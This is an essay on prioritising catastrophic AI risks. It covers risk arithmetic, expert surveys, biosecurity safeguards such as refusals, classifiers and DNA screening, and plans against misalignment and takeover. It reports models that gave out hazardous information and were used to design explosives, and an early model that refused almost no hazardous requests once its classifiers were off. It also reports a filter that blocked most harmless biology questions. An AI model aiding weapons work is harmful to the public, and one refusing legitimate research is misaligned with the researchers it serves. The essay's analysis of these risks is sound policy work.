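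Limiting spread is hard even without such an opponent. *No Place to Hide?* examined seven kinds of global disaster, including pandemics, nuclear war and large cyberattacks, and found no place resilient to all of them. Australia did best, but it still depends on foreign trade, and the isolation that keeps out a disease also makes trade harder.

The value of delay depends mostly on how people use the time. Suppose a dangerous kind of model has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in each year of use. The chance of avoiding catastrophe for ten years is 0.98 to the tenth power, or 81.7%. Releasing the model a year later leaves nine years of exposure and raises that chance to 83.4%. If developers also use the extra year to halve the annual risk, it rises to 91.4%.

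Any estimate of risk must also state the period it covers. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) criticizes calculations for using cumulative risk over a long future instead of the risk in each period. In the ten-year example, removing the danger for one year lowers the total risk by less than two percentage points, while halving it in every year lowers the total by almost nine. Advocates who have evidence only for the one-year effect should not claim the larger reduction.

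### Why reversibility needs its own weight

Expected harm puts the same value on two disasters with the same death toll, even if the world can recover from only one of them. Russian roulette shows why recovery matters. Suppose each pull of the trigger pays the player $1 million if he lives. If many players each pull once, their average payout is more than $800,000. But a player who keeps going has a 16% chance of surviving ten pulls and a 3% chance of surviving twenty. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020) calls death in this game an absorption barrier, a state that nobody leaves, and argues that ordinary cost-benefit analysis fails where one exists.

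*People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk* describes an experiment with the same structure. Participants earned money over 100 rounds. In each round they had a 2.5%, 5% or 10% chance of losing everything and being shut out of the remaining rounds, and they could pay a small sum to halve that chance. Even at a 2.5% risk in every round, someone who never paid would have about an 8% chance of reaching the end. Paying to reduce the risk in an early round helps protect the earnings from every later round.

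Governments have a further reason to treat permanent losses separately, which is that they make mistakes. An irrecoverable disaster gives them no second attempt.

How much extra weight permanence deserves is partly a moral question. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* describes one view on which extinction is bad mainly because everyone alive would die, so it is not much worse than a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that on many other views extinction is far worse, because it also prevents all future generations. People who disagree about this can still agree on the practical point about second attempts.

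The weight given to outcomes from which the world could not recover, such as extinction, should be large but finite. If it were infinite, a government could justify any measure, however harmful, that slightly reduced the chance of extinction. That would include permanent surveillance of everybody, which might itself be impossible to undo. A sensible compromise is to report both the expected harm under each policy and the chance of an unrecoverable outcome.

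Even the second figure is crude. *Total existential risk*, an encyclopedia entry that draws on the philosopher Toby Ord, notes that permanent collapse may be somewhat better or worse than extinction, although a single total counts them as equally bad. The total also includes the dangers of AI but leaves out the good future AI might help bring about.

### The arithmetic of several risks

Suppose the world faces three independent risks, with probabilities p1, p2 and p3 over some period. The chance of avoiding all of them is

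S = (1 − p1)(1 − p2)(1 − p3).

With risks of 20%, 10% and 5%, S is 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.95, or 68.4%. Halving the 20% risk raises S to about 77%. Removing the 5% risk raises it only to 72%, and removing the 10% risk raises it to 76%, slightly less than halving the 20% risk does, although both cut a risk by ten percentage points.

The small difference arises because averting one danger helps only if the others do not strike. Halving the 20% risk raises the chance of survival, S, by 8.6 percentage points when the other two risks are 10% and 5%. If they were 60% and 50%, halving it would raise S by only two points, from 16% to 18%. Reducing one risk therefore makes work on the others more valuable. Similarly, someone who thinks an AI takeover is 90% likely will see only a tenth of the value in preventing a fatal pandemic that they would see if there were no takeover risk. Some disagreements about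 how much priority to give pandemics come from different estimates of the risk of takeover.

Thorstad argues that neglecting this background risk is one of several mistakes, and that correcting them lowers the value of reducing existential risk well below leading estimates. But background risk has little effect when risks are moderate. Cutting a 10% risk by one percentage point is worth only about 10% more than cutting a 1% risk by one point. Unless some danger is very likely, planners can come close to the right answer by adding up the percentage points of risk that each policy removes.

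People can also misuse the formula to excuse new dangers. If the world already faces a large risk, adding a small one barely changes S, so a company might conclude that its small contribution is acceptable. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* argues that one distressingly high risk does not justify taking another that is easy to avoid.

### What correlation changes

The independence assumption is convenient but probably false for AI. At one extreme, if the three disasters overlap completely, so that the smaller ones occur only when the 20% one does, S is 80% and removing the two smaller risks does not change it. At the other extreme, if no two of them can happen together, S is 65% and cutting any of the risks by one percentage point raises S by one point.

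More realistically, the risks share a cause. The resulting correlation may greatly affect which policy is best even if it barely changes S. Suppose AI companies have a 50% chance of racing each other carelessly. If they race, the three risks are 30%, 15% and 7.5%. If they do not, the risks are 10%, 5% and 2.5%. The averages are still 20%, 10% and 5%, and S is 69.2%, almost the same as before. But preventing the race would raise S to 83.4%, while halving the largest risk would raise it only to 77.4%.

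Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call such shared causes risk factors and give bad global governance as an example. They add that one disaster can disable the defenses against another. For example, a terrorist attack elsewhere diverted flights to an airport that became so crowded that planes had to taxi on the runway used for takeoff. Two planes collided on that runway in the deadliest accident in aviation history.

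### How returns to effort decide the allocation

To decide where to spend, a government needs to know how much each risk responds to effort, as well as how large it is. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, work out how best to divide a fixed budget when each extra dollar against a given risk buys the same increase in the chance of surviving it. For each risk, they divide the current chance of survival by the increase the whole budget would buy. The money goes first to the risk with the lowest ratio. Spending raises that ratio, and if it reaches the next lowest, the two risks share what is left.

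In their example, humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the 4% to 9% makes the chance of surviving both 3.6%, while raising the 40% to 80%, which sounds far more impressive, makes it only 3.2%.

With milder risks and steady returns, the rule often spends the whole budget on one risk. Suppose we face only the 20% and 10% risks, and the whole budget could cut the larger by ten percentage points or the smaller by six. Spending it all on the larger gives an 81% chance of avoiding both, compared with 79% for an even split.

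Elga and colleagues then asked 2,072 Americans to divide a hypothetical $100 million among three threats to human survival. They spread the money too evenly. They responded reasonably well to how much good the money would do, but did not give enough to the threats that humanity was least likely to survive. Supplying a figure that made the comparison easier did not help. The researchers suggest showing decision-makers complete budgets, each labeled with its effect on the total risk, so they don't have to compare projects one by one. The participants were members of the public, and officials might do better.

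Returns are rarely steady in practice. They usually diminish, as the 80/20 claim assumes, but some work, such as building a vaccine factory, achieves nothing until it reaches a minimum scale. The table uses the same risks of 20%, 10% and 5%, and assumes a government has three units of effort to allocate. Under diminishing returns, each unit halves the remaining risk it is spent on. In the threshold case, three units halve a risk and anything less has no effect. The percentages in the table are the chance of avoiding all three disasters, which is 68.4% if the government does nothing.

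| Units spent on the 20%, 10% and 5% risks | Diminishing returns | Threshold of three units |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 0, 0 | 83.4% | 77.0% |
| 2, 1, 0 | 85.7% | 68.4% |
| 1, 1, 1 | 83.4% | 68.4% |

When returns diminish, it is better to spread effort across the risks, though not equally. The best plan lowers the two larger risks to 5% and spends nothing on the third, which started at 5%. An equal split does no better than putting everything into the largest risk. If effort has no effect below a threshold, only putting everything into one risk helps, and a government with just two units of effort should spend them on a different problem where small efforts make a difference.

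Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about defenses against a single danger. Because returns diminish, it is best to strengthen prevention, response and resilience together, but only when the budget is fairly large. A small budget may run out before returns on the best defense fall enough to make the others a better use of money.

Much of the disagreement about triage is about which column of the table describes AI. People who think partial measures cannot prevent a takeover believe there is a high threshold, but nobody has shown that it exists or measured where it lies.

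### What 272 experts expected

Using these formulas requires estimates of the risks. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, collected some with a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds covering 24 risks from September to November 2025. 214 of the experts completed every round.

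Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to civilization that can't be measured in money, such as the global collapse of democracy.

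They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organizations add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". The table gives the average probability of catastrophe for five of the risks. The last column is calculated from the other two and rounded to the nearest 5%.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Share of the risk removed |
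|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 45% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 45% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% | 40% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% | 45% |
| Competitive dynamics (careless racing) | 16.6% | 7% | 60% |

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With mitigations, five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralization, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. All 24 still had at least a 5% chance.

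On these figures, pragmatic measures would remove roughly half of the danger, well short of the 80% that Brundage hopes for. The comparison is loose because Saeri and colleagues deliberately did not specify the mitigations, so one expert may have pictured a transparency law and another a licensing system. The experts agreed that some reasonable effort would help, but not on what that effort would be.

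The fall in each risk is also a poor guide to tractability, meaning how easily effort can reduce the risk. The risks that started highest fell by the most points. Experts may have thought them easier to reduce or assumed that work on them was under way, but a higher number also has more room to fall. The study's design does not let us separate these explanations, and nobody asked the experts which measures would work or what they would cost. The study estimates how likely each catastrophe is, but the rule devised by Elga and colleagues also requires an estimate of how much a given budget would change that likelihood.

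The order of the top risks means little. The 95% interval for dangerous capabilities (16.9% to 26.4%) overlaps with the one for competitive dynamics (12.0% to 21.6%). The categories themselves also overlap. An AI model that helped someone make a biological weapon would belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Power centralization includes the unfair sharing of AI's benefits, so its 18% is not an estimate of the chance of dictatorship.

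Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the percentages into an overall probability of catastrophe. They did not ask for the joint probability that at least one catastrophe would happen, and they think catastrophes are likely to be correlated. If eighteen risks of 10% each were independent, the formula for S would give only a 15% chance of reaching 2030 without a catastrophe.

Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower figures, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, partly because one tournament counted only events that killed about 800 million people. The choice of respondents may also contribute to the gap. Specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher odds than forecasters with good track records do, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. Benjamin Todd's October 2026 review of AI forecasts found that the best forecasters had badly underestimated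 recent AI progress, so their lower estimates are not clearly more reliable.

The Delphi study's definition of catastrophe is the more serious problem for triage, because it includes both the end of humanity and a cyberattack that cost $100 billion but killed nobody. The study therefore mixes Brundage's worst cases with harms he would leave for later. It supports the view that AI risks deserve much more effort, but it can't show which of them are most likely to kill billions.

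### Ranking by urgency and consequence

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) ranks risks by sorting situations on two scales, urgency and consequences, without using probabilities. Urgency depends on how much harm is already occurring, how fast it spreads and how long people have to intervene. Consequences depend on the reach, duration and reversibility of the harm. The conference is a Chinese-led international body, and researchers from Beijing and Cambridge led the work.

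| | Limited consequences | Widespread consequences |
|---|---|---|
| **More urgent** | Respond quickly and contain the harm | Test for dangerous capabilities before release, and keep the means to take over, roll back or shut down |
| **Less urgent** | Manage routinely and review from time to time | Monitor over the long term and adjust early |

The grid has some advantages over a list of percentages. It treats reversibility as a separate factor and shows officials what kind of action to take. It also sorts individual situations rather than whole categories, so a fraud campaign and a stolen model can go in different boxes even though both are misuse. The World Internet Conference expects situations to move between boxes as capabilities spread and safeguards improve, and recommends regular reviews.

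The grid's judgments are qualitative, with no thresholds between boxes, so two officials could put the same danger in different boxes and neither could show that the other was wrong. The grid also omits probability, except that harm already under way counts towards urgency. An unlikely danger and a likely one can therefore share a box if both would strike fast and do lasting damage. The grid also doesn't consider how far effort could reduce each danger. It assigns every box a task but gives no guidance on how to divide money or staff among the boxes, which is the decision that triage requires.

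The grid handles slow harms that become permanent badly. It reserves the strongest precautions for dangers that are both urgent and hard to reverse, and assigns widespread harm that builds up gradually to long-term monitoring, on the assumption that there will be time to adjust. If a ruler expanded AI surveillance one step at a time, the harm could stay in the monitoring category for years because no single step was urgent enough to move it, until nobody was left in a position to object. The World Internet Conference does not define any of its five risk areas around governments using AI to repress people, and it leaves out military uses. Officials who rely on the grid would also need to ask when a slow harm will become irreversible, and act before then even if little harm is visible yet.

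## Biological weapons: several imperfect safeguards

Partial prevention works better against an AI-enabled pandemic than against the other two worst cases, because an attacker can fail at any of several stages and governments can still contain a virus after its release. Safeguards that would be inadequate alone can therefore remove most of the risk together, as long as they don't all fail for the same reason.

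### How weak barriers combine

If three safeguards each stop 70% of attempts, and getting past one doesn't make it easier to get past the next, then 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%, of attempts get through. But suppose 30% of attempts come from people with an advantage that gets them past all three, such as a job in a respected laboratory. Each safeguard still stops 70% of attempts, but they all stop the same 70%, so 30% get through.

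Testing each safeguard separately does not show whether the people who beat one tend to beat the others, so testers also need to check for this overlap.

Attackers can also try more than once. If each attempt has a 2.7% chance of success, about 25 independent attempts give an even chance of at least one success. At 30%, two attempts are enough. An attacker who could retry forever would eventually succeed even at 2.7%, but if half of all failed attempts led to arrest, the overall chance of success would be only about 5%. A refusal that nobody reports leaves the attacker free to try elsewhere. Joshua, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, describe the nonprofit Sentinel Bio's plans to develop ways to report signs of misuse to the police. They consider such reporting increasingly important alongside refusals and limits on access.

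### How much AI helps an amateur

The case for these safeguards depends partly on uplift, which is how much an AI model increases a person's ability to do harm. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risk, combines several tests into one score, its Bio Capabilities Index. The tests cover tasks such as troubleshooting failed experiments and writing code to run laboratory machines. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes a clear rise in the index from one generation of models to the next. Some newer models score below older ones in the same family, but only because they refuse more questions.

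The latest results show high ability without a sudden jump. OpenAI released its flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that the model scored about 61% on a test of practical virology problems, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%. It scored three percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on that test, but slightly lower than earlier models on two other biology tests. These scores exclude questions the model refused to answer, so they measure its knowledge rather than how much help the public can get from it.

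OpenAI's findings are similar. It rates the biological and chemical capability of GPT-Rosalind-6, a version of GPT-6 Astra for biologists, as "High", one level below "Critical". The model scored 85% on one test of hazardous knowledge when OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, to allow for ability that safety training might hide. That is above the 80% mark that OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability. With that adjustment, the model passed the mark on three of four tests.

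None of this shows what happens when an amateur uses such a model. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared novices who could use several AI models with novices who had only the internet. All the tasks were done on a computer, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants with no scientific background answered many questions, alternating between the two conditions. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, typically did one long task each.

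Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, although the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The models often did better alone than novices did using them, so people with more practice using the models might have gained more.

The best evidence on physical laboratory work is much less alarming. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory, without a teacher, to work on five tasks that modeled the production of a virus, using a harmless one. The researchers gave 77 participants access to the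 leading AI models of the time, with the biological safety filters off, and gave the other 76 only the internet.

Four people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). Because so few people finished, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success. The researchers also pooled the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further, doing better at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. The trial therefore suggests that a very large uplift from mid-2025 models is unlikely, but it does not rule out a modest one.

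Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' notebooks and AI conversations and found that faulty plans explained part of the result. Many readers had taken it as proof that the world was protected by hands-on skill, which nobody can learn from text. In one task, participants had to make a plan at the computer before starting work at the bench. The original analysis counted 56 of the people with AI as having planned correctly, only 12 of whom (21%) finished the task. But according to the notebooks, just 29 had started their last attempt with a workable plan. Among those 29, the success rate was 41%.

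Bad advice from the models therefore caused some of the failures that had looked like clumsiness. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, so repeating the trial today might well show more uplift.

### What the tests leave out

Experts typically write benchmark questions in technical language, and the answers are known. In a real laboratory, experiments fail for no obvious reason, images are ambiguous and results conflict. Novices may not know what to ask, and may not notice when an answer is wrong. Seeing a technique demonstrated also matters, and both groups in the trial by Hong and colleagues rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

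Newer tests are designed to capture more of this. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks built on raw experimental data, because tests based on charts chosen for publication may miss the ambiguity. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records that real laboratories had at 20 decision points and asked them to choose the next experiment. The best two agents met about 41% of the criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge to choose better. Better prompting or training might therefore close some of the gap quickly.

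OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 also covers a test of how much of a laboratory workflow the model can carry out by itself. Turner (2026) notes in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* that this was a simulation with harmless organisms. Even the randomized trial provided a stocked laboratory and set each step as a separate task, whereas an attacker would have to get the materials, set up the premises and make the steps work together.

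These gaps mostly mean that test scores overstate the present danger, but they also make it hard to know when the danger becomes real. Testers can watch an AI model succeed at a cyberattack because the whole attack happens on a computer, but a biological attack needs physical work that nobody can ethically test from start to finish. SecureBio therefore expects dangerous capability to emerge gradually, with no clear threshold for a government to watch. This favors building safeguards before the evidence is conclusive.

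### Refusals and filters

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. They also run classifiers, separate programs that check questions and answers and block the hazardous ones. Both measures work mainly against people with little skill or patience, and both give the company a record of who tried.

SecureBio measures refusals with 542 questions in three tiers, from subjects it thinks nobody should get help with to ordinary biology that everyone should be able to ask about. A good safeguard blocks the dangerous questions and lets the harmless ones through. The results for two models come from SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026):

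| Model and date | Hazardous questions refused | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, late October | about 99% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, early November | about 99% | 57% |
| Grok 4.7, early October | 88.5% | 97–99% |
| Grok 4.7, early November | about 80% | 97–99% |

Anthropic's filter blocked almost everything dangerous, but in October it also blocked most of the harmless questions, many of which were close to sensitive subjects. A week later, Claude answered many more of the harmless questions while refusing about as many hazardous ones, so better filters can block honest biologists less often without weakening protection. Grok became more permissive in the same period. Developers report how well their safeguards work at release, so their reports would not have shown either change.

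A developer can also lose one layer of protection without any visible effect. When SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with the classifiers off, the model refused only 2.1% of the hazardous requests in one test, whereas earlier models had refused all of them. With the classifiers on, the system still blocked every request, so an ordinary user would not have noticed that the protection depended almost entirely on the classifiers. SecureBio reported the problem, and before release OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request even without the classifiers.

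Refusals don't stop people who download an open model, because they can run it without the developer's filters. Closed models have also given out sensitive information. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants said they had little difficulty getting it from the mid-2025 models. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports University of Cambridge research showing that Boko Haram militants used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other tools for purposes that included designing explosives.

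### Verified access for biologists

Much of the knowledge needed for a weapon is also needed for a vaccine, so a filter strict enough for the public will obstruct legitimate research. Companies can partly resolve this conflict by vetting users before giving them more advanced capabilities, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all run programs that do this.

OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology, on 30 October. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), it is the same underlying model as GPT-6 Astra, with different limits on what it will answer and who may use it. In a test of hazardous knowledge, GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of questions, while GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2%. To get access, an organization must show that it does legitimate work in the life sciences, has a credible use for the model and controls who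 can log in. Qualified people must review the model's output before it guides an experiment. OpenAI says the model still refuses requests to make biological weapons.

Verification stops strangers but does little against trusted insiders. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an army biodefense laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. An insider like that could pass the identity checks of both AI companies and DNA suppliers. This is the case where 30% of attempts get through instead of 2.7%. Logging and human review matter here because they continue after the organization has approved a user.

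Each company now sets its own rules. SecureBio wants a national standard that would deny unverified users advanced biological capabilities by default. This would end the advantage of companies that check users less strictly, but it would also concentrate a valuable technology in approved institutions.

### Screening DNA orders

An attacker with a design still needs physical material, and many laboratories buy synthetic DNA from commercial suppliers. Suppliers that screen orders compare each one with databases of dangerous sequences, check who the customer is and decide whether to fill it. This works regardless of which AI model the customer used, if any.

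Suppose suppliers that screen orders handle 80% of all orders and catch 95% of the dangerous ones they receive. A careless buyer, who picks a supplier without considering whether it screens, has a 0.80 × 0.95, or 76%, chance of being caught. A careful buyer goes to a supplier that does not screen and is not caught. If half of all dangerous buyers are careful, screening stops 38% of them. Perfect detection would raise that to only 40%, while getting every supplier to screen would raise it to 95%, even with detection still at 95%.

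Sentinel Bio has set similar targets for 2030. It wants more than 80% of companies to screen orders and customers, and 90% of providers to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants to keep buyers from finding out which suppliers might let an order through. If that secrecy held, a careful buyer would be no more likely than a careless one to get a dangerous order through. The secrecy may be hard to maintain, since honest buyers who must use approved suppliers need to know which ones are approved.

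Screening also has technical limits. Most systems check for resemblance to known threats, but AI is helping scientists design sequences that resemble nothing in nature. Joshua and colleagues admit that screening gene-length orders alone is no longer enough because of new laboratory techniques. They add that AI agents may make many current screening methods inadequate unless developers update those methods. They are working on stronger methods but say they would give screening a lower priority if it stopped being effective enough. Benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA inside the buyer's own laboratory, are another weak point. As far as Joshua and colleagues can tell, nobody works full time on securing these machines.

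Screening is expensive and delays orders, so suppliers that skip it can win customers from those that don't. Gammack, who heads a DNA company, makes this complaint in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. He and other suppliers are therefore asking for rules to replace voluntary screening.

### The law on DNA suppliers

In 2002, researchers showed they could build a working virus from synthetic DNA. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes American screening policy since then as a series of reactions. Companies developed their own screening software in the mid-2000s. In April 2024, the White House published a framework that made screening a condition of federal research funding. In May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace it, and the replacement came out on 5 November 2026,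 15 months late.

NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains the new rules, which take full effect in October 2027. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and benchtop synthesizers, only from certified suppliers. The suppliers have to:

- screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified
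- check who their customers are
- report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.

A benchtop machine must not run any job that a verified screener has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. NIST will run simulated attacks on suppliers, which until now have largely vouched for themselves. Institutions that break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and a single researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

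The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Terrorist groups are unlikely to receive federal research grants, so the policy mostly binds the buyers who least concern security officials. It protects against terrorists mainly indirectly, because suppliers that sell to federally funded laboratories may find it simpler to screen all their customers. Suppliers with only private customers have little reason to start screening. The policy is also easy to weaken, because a future president can change it and NIST's work depends on funding.

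The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) would close most of the gap. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced it on 29 January 2026, and Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, joined him. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require DNA suppliers to screen orders and customers. AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* says that this duty would apply to every supplier selling to American customers, with audits and simulated attacks to check compliance. Mondaq reports that the bill would also create a NIST program to test new biosecurity tools and have the government review its scattered powers over biological risks.

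On 3 June an open letter urged Congress to make DNA synthesis screening and record-keeping mandatory. According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), the signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, and leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA. Such wide agreement is unusual in AI policy, but the AI companies would pay little for screening because DNA suppliers would bear most of the cost.

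The letter asked Congress to act during the current session. By mid-November NTI was instead calling for a law early in the next Congress that would combine S. 3741 with a House bill, H.R. 10197. The sponsors will have to reintroduce both bills in January. Under NTI's proposal the Commerce Department would then have a year to write the rules, so even a quick law might not apply to private sales before 2028. The measure could take two years from first bill to binding rule, even though few measures in AI policy have so much support and so few opponents.

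American rules cannot cover every DNA synthesis provider in the world. About 34% of them are in China, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, which recommends adding screening to the agenda for talks between the two governments. Screening is a promising subject for an agreement because neither country would have to slow its AI industry. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that screening could also spread without a treaty. If the United States makes it a condition of selling to its market, foreign suppliers that want American customers may adopt it.

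Europe is moving in the same direction. The British government published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. The European Commission's Biotech Act, proposed in December 2025, would make screening mandatory for suppliers in the EU. Britain has also set up an AI Biosecurity Lab to speed up medical research and keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the lab has £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI companies may therefore be its largest funders, which could become awkward if its findings reflect badly on their products.

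### After a release

Refusals, access checks and DNA screening are meant to keep attackers from getting what they need to make a biological weapon. If they fail, the outbreak must first be detected. Routine wastewater testing can find an unfamiliar pathogen earlier than hospitals, which usually recognize a new disease only after patients fall ill. The Tony Blair Institute's *A new national purpose* calls for such testing at British airports. An early warning leaves fewer infections to contain, but only if officials act on it instead of waiting for certainty.

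Protective equipment and cleaner air slow the spread of disease. Good respirators protect nurses, power workers and delivery drivers, who have to keep working during an outbreak. Filters, ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet light reduce how much airborne virus people breathe indoors. Once installed, they work without anyone having to diagnose the disease or change their behavior, and they also reduce ordinary illness when there is no attack. They are less useful against diseases that do not spread through the air, and fitting them in most buildings would take years.

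Vaccines and treatments can end an outbreak, but they arrive after the other safeguards. The first Covid vaccines set a record by winning approval about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. AI may shorten the wait. OpenAI offers its biology model to approved teams that work on early detection, diagnostics and medical countermeasures. Faster design will remove only part of the delay, because manufacturers still have to test the product on people and make billions of doses.

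### Defense instead of denial

Andrew Snyder-Beattie thinks measures like these should come first. He published his plan, *The four pillars*, in October 2025 while running biosecurity work at the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). It consists of protective equipment, "biohardening" (physical barriers and sterilization throughout buildings), early detection and rapid medical countermeasures. He puts the chance that a biological catastrophe will wipe out humanity in our lifetimes at 1% to 3%. His team believes the plan could cut the worst risks by at least half, according to 80,000 Hours, which interviewed him.

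He argues that a determined attacker has too many possible weapons for anyone to anticipate them all. The Soviet program pursued several very different kinds of engineered pathogen. But every pathogen has to enter a human body before it can do harm, so a physical barrier works even against a disease nobody has imagined. A pathogen that could cause a catastrophe also has to spread widely, which makes it detectable. The equipment, barriers and early warning are meant to save lives at the start and keep essential industries running, giving the rest of society time to make more equipment and develop medicines.

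Shared weaknesses among safeguards support his argument. If one advantage defeats all three safeguards and 30% of attempts get through, adding a fourth check that the same advantage defeats would leave the figure at 30%. A stock of respirators that halved the deaths from any release would halve the expected harm, because a convincing identity or a clever order does not make a filter less effective. Such defenses also work when the attacker used an open model or a foreign supplier.

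Others have come to share part of this view. The Hoover Institution says that strategies can no longer rely only on limiting access to powerful tools, and calls for more investment in surveillance, vaccines and diagnostics. It still wants independent auditors to check laboratories and companies.

There are good reasons to doubt how much the plan would achieve. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Snyder-Beattie for 80,000 Hours, introduced parts of it as "crazy-sounding". The estimate that the plan would halve the risk comes from the team that designed it, and nobody can test that estimate without a real pandemic. Masks protect only people who have them and wear them properly, and they quickly became a political quarrel during Covid. Governments also neglect equipment that sits unused. The United States handed out most of the respirators in its national stockpile during the 2009 flu pandemic and had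 largely failed to replace them when Covid arrived.

The plan also accepts that some attacks will happen. It aims to keep civilization going through the worst pandemic, but an outbreak could kill a great many people before the defenses took effect. DNA screening can stop an attack before anyone dies. It costs governments little, and its rules for federally funded science will be in force within a year. A government with little money and attention should therefore finish the screening law, which mainly needs a vote in Congress, and spend most of its new biosecurity money on defenses that do not depend on predicting the attacker.

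## Loss of control: plans for different levels of political will

Protecting against loss of control conflicts more directly with the race to build AI than buying respirators does, which a government can do without slowing anyone's research. Researchers need time to study each generation of models before companies use it to build the next. How much time they get depends on political will, meaning the cost and effort governments and companies will accept to reduce the risk.

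In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, described five plans for five levels of political will. The plans differ mainly in lead time, the months or years that a developer or state can spend on safety before a rival catches up.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Lead time | What they do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
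| A | The major powers, acting together | About 10 years | Extensive safety research while AI capability rises slowly under control |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | A focused safety effort |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months | Work on misalignment, then a fast and possibly messy handoff to AI systems |
| D | A small team inside a company | Almost none | As much safety research as a little computing power allows, and preparation for a handoff |
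| E | Almost nobody | None | Attempts to raise political will |

A handoff is the point when people let AI systems take over the work of making later systems safe. A company with a few months to prepare would have to trust systems it had barely tested, while ten years would give researchers time to find faults and start again.

Greenblatt puts the chance of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. For the plans in between, the closest estimates are for Plans C and D in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a 2026 scenario he wrote with five others, which closely resemble his own Plans C and D. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, reports that Greenblatt gave about a 20% chance of takeover under the scenario's Plan C and 45% under its Plan D. All these figures are personal judgments. Greenblatt came second among 413 entrants in a 2025 AI forecasting contest, according to Zvi's *Introduction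 for and Reactions to Plan A*, but skill at predicting a year of AI progress may not carry over to predicting an event that has never happened.

### Why the safest plan gets less of the effort

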